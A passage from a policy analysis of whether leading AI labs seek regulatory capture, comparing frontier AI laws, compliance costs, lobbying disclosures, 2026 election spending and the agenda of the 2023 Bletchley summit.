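| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Test for catastrophic risks, hire an outside evaluator, publish risk reports every six months, secure the model; the government could block releases | Rises with global revenue and repeated violations, with no figure given | No exemption |

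A start-up that managed to train a frontier model in California would have few duties under SB 53. It would have to publish facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, as do those in New York and Illinois.

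Most AI start-ups don't train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. SB 53 probably doesn't cover a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model either, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the developer itself has used.

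The EU's rules are less favorable to small developers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30 percent of turnover, while a company with a turnover above €500 million can be fined at most 3 percent. The European Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small developer would probably pay less than the maximum, but its investors still have to consider the worst case.

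The EU AI Act's duties are also hard to interpret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" about how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Where the law is vague, a company without a legal department has to pay someone to find out what it requires.

European small businesses did not see the rules for large models as a threat. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted requirements on these models, while some of their developers opposed a separate tier of stricter rules. Small firms that build on a large model have good reason to want its developer to do the safety work, since some of it may otherwise fall to them.

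Legislators changed the American laws in ways that helped both small and large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a similar cut in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $7 billion by October 2025, and $1 million is about 0.014 percent of that. The revenue threshold counts against the charge that the labs want rules that keep out small rivals, but penalties this small are what we would expect if the labs wanted weak rules.

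### What compliance costs

Critics of the EU AI Act can cite high estimates of compliance costs. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* puts the cost at around €300,000 for a small or medium-sized business that launches one AI product, based on European Commission data. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 initially and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. An EU impact assessment gave a lower estimate of €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, which *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) considers too low.

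These estimates concern individual AI products, and the German one is for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. They are weak evidence about the burden of rules for frontier models. A start-up that trains no models could still face these costs under rules that deal mostly with present harms. The part of the Act that AI ethics critics care about most may therefore burden small firms more than the part about catastrophic risk.

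*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a December 2023 paper by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, estimated that compliance for each model would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build it. The estimate assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months on each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. These assumptions are fairly cautious, but the estimate predates the code of practice, and the real costs could be higher.

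The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments underestimate such costs. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examined a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department. The official estimate was 333 hours of work. AEI asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work and got 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. This is weak evidence, since the answers differ by a factor of four and one is below the official figure. Even 1,140 hours would cost only $228,000 at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour.

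The effect of a fixed cost is easy to see in an example. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* simulates start-ups with revenues of $2 million and $20 million whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The table applies the higher cost to larger companies as well, and then adds an exemption below $500 million in revenue:

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
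|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | $2 million | 30% | 0 |
| Larger start-up | $20 million | 3% | 0 |
| Company just over the line | $501 million | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Leading lab | $7 billion | 0.009% | 0.009% |

Without the exemption, the small start-up pays about 3,500 times as large a share of its revenue as the lab does. With it, only the two large companies pay anything, and the amount is negligible for both. A real audit and security programme could easily cost ten times as much, but that would still be only about 1 percent of revenue for the company just above the exemption threshold.

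Revenue, however, is a misleading measure for young companies that train frontier models, because they may have a lot of capital and almost no sales. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the computing for a final training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. A company that can pay that can also pay $600,000, which is less than 1 percent of it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise defends a stricter requirement, that developers present a structured argument that their system is safe, on the grounds that the few developers who would have to comply could afford it.

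### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that a well-meant technology law can help the largest companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained market share relative to other suppliers.

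The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The study shows that the largest firms can gain from a rule that also applies to them, but not that Google or Facebook wanted the law.

The comparison with AI safety law is weak in one respect, because small technology suppliers had no general exemption from the GDPR, while small AI developers are exempt from most of SB 53. But an exemption might not solve another problem found in the study. The websites were choosing which suppliers to trust, and many apparently thought a large one was safer. A hospital or bank buying an AI model could do the same. If the leading labs have published safety frameworks and passed independent audits, a cautious buyer may insist on both, and an exempt start-up would then have to pay for an audit or lose the sale.

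Even this effect should be modest for frontier models. There were hundreds of small suppliers for websites to drop in 2018, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them are large.

### Disclosure and the power to stop a release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are transparency laws, under which a developer has to publish certain information before or when it releases a model but doesn't need anyone's approval. New York and Illinois come a little closer to licensing, because a large frontier developer may not operate there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement contains little more than names, addresses and the company's major owners, and officials accept it without evaluating the model.

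The charge that safety rules keep small competitors out of the market is therefore weak against these laws. Illinois's audit requirement is heavier, but it applies only to large developers, and the Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Both companies would have to pay for audits, while the small competitors they are accused of trying to burden would not.

Anthropic's June framework gives critics more to object to because it would let the government stop a release. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the framework would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

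Anthropic offered the blocking power as a set of options. In the main one, a government agency would review a developer's reports and the outside evaluation. It could act if any of these problems existed:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

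The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggested several checks on this power, such as making the agency go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model unless the agency intervenes, whereas a licensing system would keep the model off the market until an official approves it. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore delay every developer under licensing but almost none under the framework. Developers would still need a qualified evaluator, though, and Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. If there are too few evaluators, developers would have to wait for them instead of the agency.

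The financial test answers much of this objection for now, because a company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending would not have to queue for an evaluation. The rules would be most likely to hurt a newcomer that had just raised several billion dollars, which could pay for the evaluation but might not be able to withstand a delay of several months.

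Critics can also reply that exemptions don't last. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. New York's regulator can already add reporting requirements. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". A lab could support a generous exemption today and benefit when someone else removes it. There is no sign that Anthropic is planning this. Its July 2025 transparency proposal had a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The June 2026 framework raised the threshold to $500 million, which would exempt more small competitors. Amodei emphasized such exemptions when he answered Sacks that August.

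The June framework is also stricter than the draft bill that leaked in October, although Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the framework. In June, Anthropic suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators, rate them, and assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes were high. It opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Critics who fear barriers to entry therefore have a better case against the June text than against the October draft, which is more open to the criticism that its rules are weak.

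### The comparison with drug approval

Amodei compares AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies make or operate them badly. The drug comparison is the most worrying for small firms. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that stricter American drug regulation badly damaged the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies lost much less and gained from the weaker competition.

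Amodei himself complains that drug regulators are slow. In the essay that presented the June framework, he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work. He wanted faster approval for drugs that AI helps discover. He didn't explain what would keep an AI regulator from becoming just as slow, although the checks in Anthropic's framework are partly meant to prevent that.

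The comparison with drug approval is limited. Small drug companies need approval just as large ones do, but small AI companies would be exempt under every American proposal in the table that has a revenue threshold. Drug trials also take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, whereas evaluators can test a model in weeks. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, adds that training a frontier model already costs on the order of $100 million, which most firms can't afford with or without regulation.

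Drug approval is a better guide to what might happen if governments extended AI licensing to ordinary models. Many small drug firms develop a promising compound and then sell it, or the whole company, to a large firm that can pay for the final trials. Small AI developers might do the same, and the leading labs would then own much of what their would-be competitors had invented.

### Thresholds and cheaper computing

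A fixed computing threshold covers more developers each year because computing gets cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the cost of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, at about $7 million in 2024. If prices halved every two years, a rate assumed here for illustration, the same run would cost $3.5 million in 2026 and less than $900,000 in 2030. A university department or a small start-up could then cross the threshold.

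Crossing the threshold costs more than these figures suggest, because they leave out staff and experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching it at tens of millions of euros. The direction is the same under either estimate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that many models have passed or may pass the EU threshold despite being much smaller than the best-known ones, and that their developers' compliance costs are rising significantly as a result.

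This argument is strong against the EU's threshold but fairly weak against the American ones. At the same assumed rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $9 million in 2030, so a start-up could count as a frontier developer under California's law. But it would have only the light duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

Officials can also raise the thresholds. The European Commission must change the EU's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. If legislators do nothing, more developers will become subject to the rules.

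Cheaper computing affects the danger of models as well as the burden of the rules. Anthropic notes that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense. The European Commission warns that some models below its threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because they reach so many users. A government that kept raising the threshold to spare small developers could therefore exempt models as dangerous as those it once regulated. A capability threshold would avoid this, but a developer might not know until after training whether its model exceeded it, which would make it hard for a start-up to plan its budget.

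### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

SB 53 doesn't prevent developers from publishing their models' weights. In one way the law is easier on open-weight developers, because they have to report only the incidents they discover and can't see most of what users do with a downloaded model.

A power to block releases is much harder on developers who publish their models' weights. Suppose two models are equally good at helping someone design a biological weapon. One lab keeps its weights private, watches for suspicious requests and closes the accounts of people who make them. The other publishes its weights, so users can remove its safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would judge each model with its active safeguards, and could reasonably pass the first and fail the second. Anthropic also wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, but that doesn't help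 a developer who has no way to meet them.

Because developers can't recall published weights, the agency would also have to decide before release. In practice, open-weight developers would face something close to licensing even if the law didn't call it that. A recital in the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls for early notice of planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder afterwards.

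None of this proves favouritism. Whether stopping such a release would be justified depends on the size of the risk, as with licensing in general.

The argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website) at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights later that month. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" and that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios.

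Sacks had a point about who would bear the burden. As Axios noted, American regulators can't directly control a Chinese lab's release of an open-weight model, and once the weights are public, companies and governments may be able to run it themselves. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host such a model, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. A blocking rule would therefore be most effective against American open-weight developers. If the rule discouraged those developers from publishing, American start-ups that build on open models would have fewer to choose from, even though the rule exempted them.

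But K3 also makes the rule a poor way for Anthropic to protect itself. While the government was holding up a new Claude model, customers could switch to a cheaper Chinese one that no American agency had reviewed. A company looking for protection would do better to ask for a ban on Chinese models than for a test its own models might fail.

K3 is a harder problem for the exemptions. Moonshot would come under Anthropic's framework only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. A frontier lab below both thresholds, American or foreign, would be exempt however dangerous its model was. Congress could cover such labs by lowering the thresholds, but it would then regulate some of the small competitors that the exemption was meant to protect.

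## Whether the companies' lobbying matches their public safety positions

If the barrier version of the charge is right, companies that warn of catastrophe should have lobbied for strict rules. But on the main American bills since 2024, most of the large AI companies asked for weaker rules or kept quiet, though Anthropic is a partial exception.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May and June 2023 Altman toured world capitals, telling audiences and heads of government that AI needed global regulation. On 20 June Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing what OpenAI had asked for in private. *TIME* had obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

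The draft AI Act put strict duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Some lawmakers wanted general-purpose models such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to count as high-risk. Three OpenAI employees raised concerns about this with Commission officials in June 2022, and the company followed up in September with a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and the freedom to update a model for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

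OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

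The timing slightly weakens the charge that OpenAI was inconsistent. It sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. OpenAI also told *TIME* that European policymakers had requested the paper. However, Altman was still criticizing the Act during his 2023 tour. In May he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then retracted the statement.

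A company can also hold both positions honestly. Altman wanted licences for future models much more powerful than those of 2023, while the white paper was about products already on sale. Some of the requests were sensible, since drafting a job advertisement is very different from deciding who gets the job. But strict rules for future models and light ones for current products are what the distraction version predicts, and OpenAI's conduct in Brussels is the best example of this in any of the companies' lobbying. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made the related complaint that OpenAI described its own safety measures at length but refused when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

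### Positions on the American bills

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the first hard test in the United States. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Two former OpenAI employees replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed. Meta also objected, mainly because of the bill's effect on open models. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes, and Anthropic ended up cautiously in favour.

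In its March 2025 submission to the White House for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with federal officials and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In its own submission, Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models.

This affects how one reads the letter on SB 1047. OpenAI asked Washington for a voluntary arrangement, whereas a company that sincerely preferred federal safety rules to state ones would have asked for something about as strict as the California bill. The arrangement was also much weaker than the licensing agency Altman had described two years earlier.

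The table compares each company's public stance with its actions on three state bills and on the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025.

| Company | Public stance | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | State-law moratorium (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023, lighter rules by 2025 | Opposed | Sought changes | Supported when signed | Silent on the text, but had asked for preemption |
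| Anthropic | Transparency laws, then power to block models from 2026 | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Supported | No position at first, supported when signed | Opposed |
| Google | AI is too important not to regulate | Sought amendments | Silent | Silent | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Licensing for the most capable models in 2023 | Sought amendments | Silent | Silent | Reportedly lobbied for it |
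| Meta | Open models and light rules | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Silent, but an alliance it co-founded opposed the bill | Reportedly lobbied for it |

The last column is based partly on a June 2025 *Financial Times* report that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. The same month, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that a ban on state regulation would hold the country back. A company's scientists and lobbyists can disagree, which is one reason to be careful about inferring its policy from its researchers' public statements.

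A company with no position listed in the table was not necessarily neutral. Trade associations such as TechNet, whose members include several of the big AI companies, fought both California bills. A member company can therefore help pay for a campaign against a safety law while avoiding the embarrassment of opposing it in its own name.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom about SB 53, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. This would have reduced duplicate paperwork, but the federal testing was voluntary, so a state duty would have depended partly on an agreement the company could leave.

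In June 2025, Clark said Anthropic had no official position on New York's RAISE Act but worried that it might burden smaller firms, which is awkward for the claim that safety-focused labs want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Before signing the law that December, the governor negotiated amendments that made it milder, including a large cut in penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law and used the occasion to ask for a federal one. Both companies also supported Illinois's SB 315 in 2026, which included compulsory audits.

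Bloomberg Government reported that major AI companies and the Trump administration both preferred one federal standard to separate state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his "minimally burdensome" policy. The companies got some of the pressure on states that they wanted, and no federal safety law was passed in return.

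### Federal lobbying totals

Companies that lobby the US government have to report their spending every quarter. These are the amounts for the five companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | about 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | about 3 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Google | over 10 (Alphabet) | 13.1 (Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.57 |
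| Microsoft | over 10 | 9.36 | 2.6 | 2.69 |
| Meta | over 10 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |

Most of the figures for 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Google's total depends on whether it includes Google's parent company, Alphabet. The advocacy group Tech Oversight includes Alphabet and gives $4.1 million for the first quarter.

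Lobbying spending has grown much faster at OpenAI and Anthropic than at the older companies. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, when it hired its first in-house lobbyist, and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian site Digi.no that cites the *Financial Times*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Meta still spends the most, and in 2025 it spent more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

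OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

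The watchdog's figures don't match the table. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the amounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only about $4.4 million. The watchdog may have counted some fees twice, because outside lobbying firms report their fees separately and companies normally include them in their own totals. Both sets of figures show spending rising steeply.

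None of these sums measures lobbying on AI safety. Axios lists copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects OpenAI disclosed, and child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy among Meta's. Companies don't have to break down their totals by subject, so the disclosures don't show how much was spent on copyright and how much on a testing rule. Henshall (2024) noted that nobody outside the companies knew how much of their spending concerned AI at all.

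The disclosures seldom show a company's position either. Lobbyists must list the issues and bills they worked on and the parts of the government they contacted, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. Meta's entry for "AI transparency" would read the same whether its lobbyists were promoting a disclosure law or trying to block it. If Anthropic and Meta lobbied on opposite sides of preemption, their forms could be identical.

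Evidence of the positions companies take when lobbying has to come from letters, leaks and people who attended the meetings. Henshall reported that companies which sounded cooperative in public tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in private. The documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels are consistent with this, though Henshall's claim is a generalisation about many firms.

The spending is large enough to matter even when it is unclear whether it supported or opposed regulation. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, many of them for hospitals, banks, media companies and arms makers. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for just six technology companies, including all five in the table, in the second quarter of 2026. The election spending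 shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in 2026, and people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides.

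Leading the Future began in August 2025. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year from donors including Andreessen's firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The group says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. In practice, this means opposing state safety laws when Congress has passed no federal one.

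Its rival is Public First, whose parent is Public First Action, a nonprofit run by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the nonprofit as opposing federal efforts to quash state AI rules. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, together more than eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

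Sources disagree on how far these gifts count as election spending. Reuters described the first as money to back candidates. But when Anthropic (2026) announced the second, it said both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any election.

Such a restriction doesn't necessarily stop a donation from increasing what a group spends on candidates. Suppose a group has $20 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend half on education and half on candidates. If a donor then gives it $10 million for education only, the group can move its own education money to candidates. The donor has kept its promise, but spending on candidates has doubled. Outsiders can't tell whether Public First Action did this, because it doesn't disclose its donors.

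Amodei's own gift had no such limit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that he gave the money to the Public First super PAC in May. Anthropic's employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's tracker lists 80 contributions to Alex Bores, worth $263,000, and 69 to Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills.

Meta has its own network of super PACs. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The $110 million total is more than four times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025, which was a record for the company.

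Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It argues that a tiny number of donors is drowning out the public. The total is useful for that argument, but it combines money from donors who wanted conflicting laws.

Bores, a New York assemblyman and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million more. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June.

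*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. The result is weak evidence that money decided the race, since his supporters seem to have outspent his opponents. Bores had also warned that other legislators would see what happened to him and avoid regulating AI. An attack can deter them even if it doesn't change a single vote, and election results wouldn't reveal that effect.

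OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December, but six months later a group that its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund was trying to end the career of one of the law's sponsors. Brockman's money is his own, not the company's. Still, a state legislator deciding whether to write the next AI bill would probably pay more attention to the attack ads than to OpenAI's friendly statement.

The networks pulled back after the primaries as voters turned against data centres. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. AI groups' largest general election bet was on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that they had spent nearly $4.1 million on her primary runoff and the general election combined. Public First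 called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Public First's record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a candidate who lost in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' $250 million to cryptocurrency groups.

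Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the win to anger about data centres, so the election should not be treated as a vote on catastrophic risk. The losses still show that the companies can't count on buying the legislature they want, which counts against any theory that money automatically leads to capture.

### Judging each company

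OpenAI's lobbying matched its public position least well. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but over the next two years OpenAI opposed the strictest state bill, sought a way around a milder one and asked for federal relief from state laws. Its record has improved since, and its support for compulsory audits in Illinois is a real concession, but it endorsed RAISE only after the governor had softened the bill.

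Anthropic's lobbying matched its public safety positions more closely than the other companies' did. It supported SB 53 when no other large lab would, opposed the moratorium, and gave $40 million to a group that defends state laws. But it also worked to soften SB 1047 before leaning towards supporting it, and it held back on RAISE until the outcome was clear. The preemption clause in its leaked draft bill would have undone some of the laws Anthropic had praised.

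Google is harder to judge because it has said little about particular bills. Its request for preemption and its reported lobbying for the moratorium suggest that it favors weak rules, which is in tension with Hassabis's warnings. But Hassabis runs only one part of the company, and there is no reason to assume he directs its lobbyists.

Microsoft gets less criticism than it deserves. In May 2023 it endorsed a new agency and licences for the most capable models, much as Altman had. Two years later, its lobbyists were reportedly asking the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Critics may have overlooked this because Nadella doesn't talk about extinction, so people don't think of Microsoft as a safety-focused company that reversed its position.

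Meta has been the most consistent of the five. It said it wanted light rules and spent far more than the others to get them. That means it wasn't hypocritical, but it may still be guilty of capture, since a company can openly push policy away from the public interest. LeCun was still at Meta when he accused the heads of three rival labs of trying to capture regulation, though Meta, judged by spending, was trying harder than any of them.

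### What opposition to strict bills proves

Resisting strict bills is evidence against the barrier version of the accusation, but doesn't refute it. A lab might oppose a state bill that makes it liable for disasters and still want a federal licence that keeps newcomers out. The preference for federal rules in Kwon's letter is consistent with this. The March 2025 submission mostly rules it out for OpenAI, because the company did not mention licences even though a sympathetic administration was asking what it wanted. It remains possible for Anthropic, which proposed a federal power to block models in its June 2026 framework, although with the exemptions for smaller firms.

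Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the word "capture" is too kind, because big business is "the father of the regulations" and doesn't need to capture what it created. This describes Anthropic's draft bill fairly well, but not SB 1047 or the first version of RAISE, which legislators passed over the objections of most of the industry.

The weak-rules version explains the companies' lobbying better, but it fits some companies more closely than others. Meta has no reputation for safety to exploit, and it lobbies like any firm that dislikes regulation. The accusation fits OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 quite closely. It fits Anthropic only partly, because Anthropic paid for a campaign for stricter rules, which a company that wanted only weak ones would have had no reason to do.

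A company may also oppose a bill because it honestly believes the bill is bad, so it is useful to check what the company asks for instead. Anthropic proposed detailed amendments to SB 1047 and later endorsed a narrower law. OpenAI responded to the bill by calling for federal action, then asked the federal government for very little.

Much of the confusion comes from treating "the labs" as one actor. Stigler guessed that concentrated industries could fund a joint campaign more easily. AI is among the most concentrated industries, yet in the congressional primary on which AI groups spent the most, OpenAI's president helped fund attacks on a candidate whom Anthropic-backed groups were spending millions of dollars to elect.

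## Whether leading labs set the agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit

Lobbying records reveal little about how companies influence which problems a government takes up, although policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named this channel of influence most often. Critics often cite the AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 as an example. They accuse the leading labs of steering Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. The government has since published enough letters, registers and meeting records for outsiders to check much of this accusation.

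### What the summit covered

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the subject to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit would focus on the dangers of misuse (for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks) and loss of control. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international bodies. They also capped attendance at around 100 people.

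On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government called a world first. It committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of AI. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, attendees thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing.

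A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together on safety tests. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Meta and Mistral, which publish open-weight models. China was not on the list. Everything the companies agreed to was voluntary. Several companies had published their safety policies before the summit, and Sunak launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

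### The accusation

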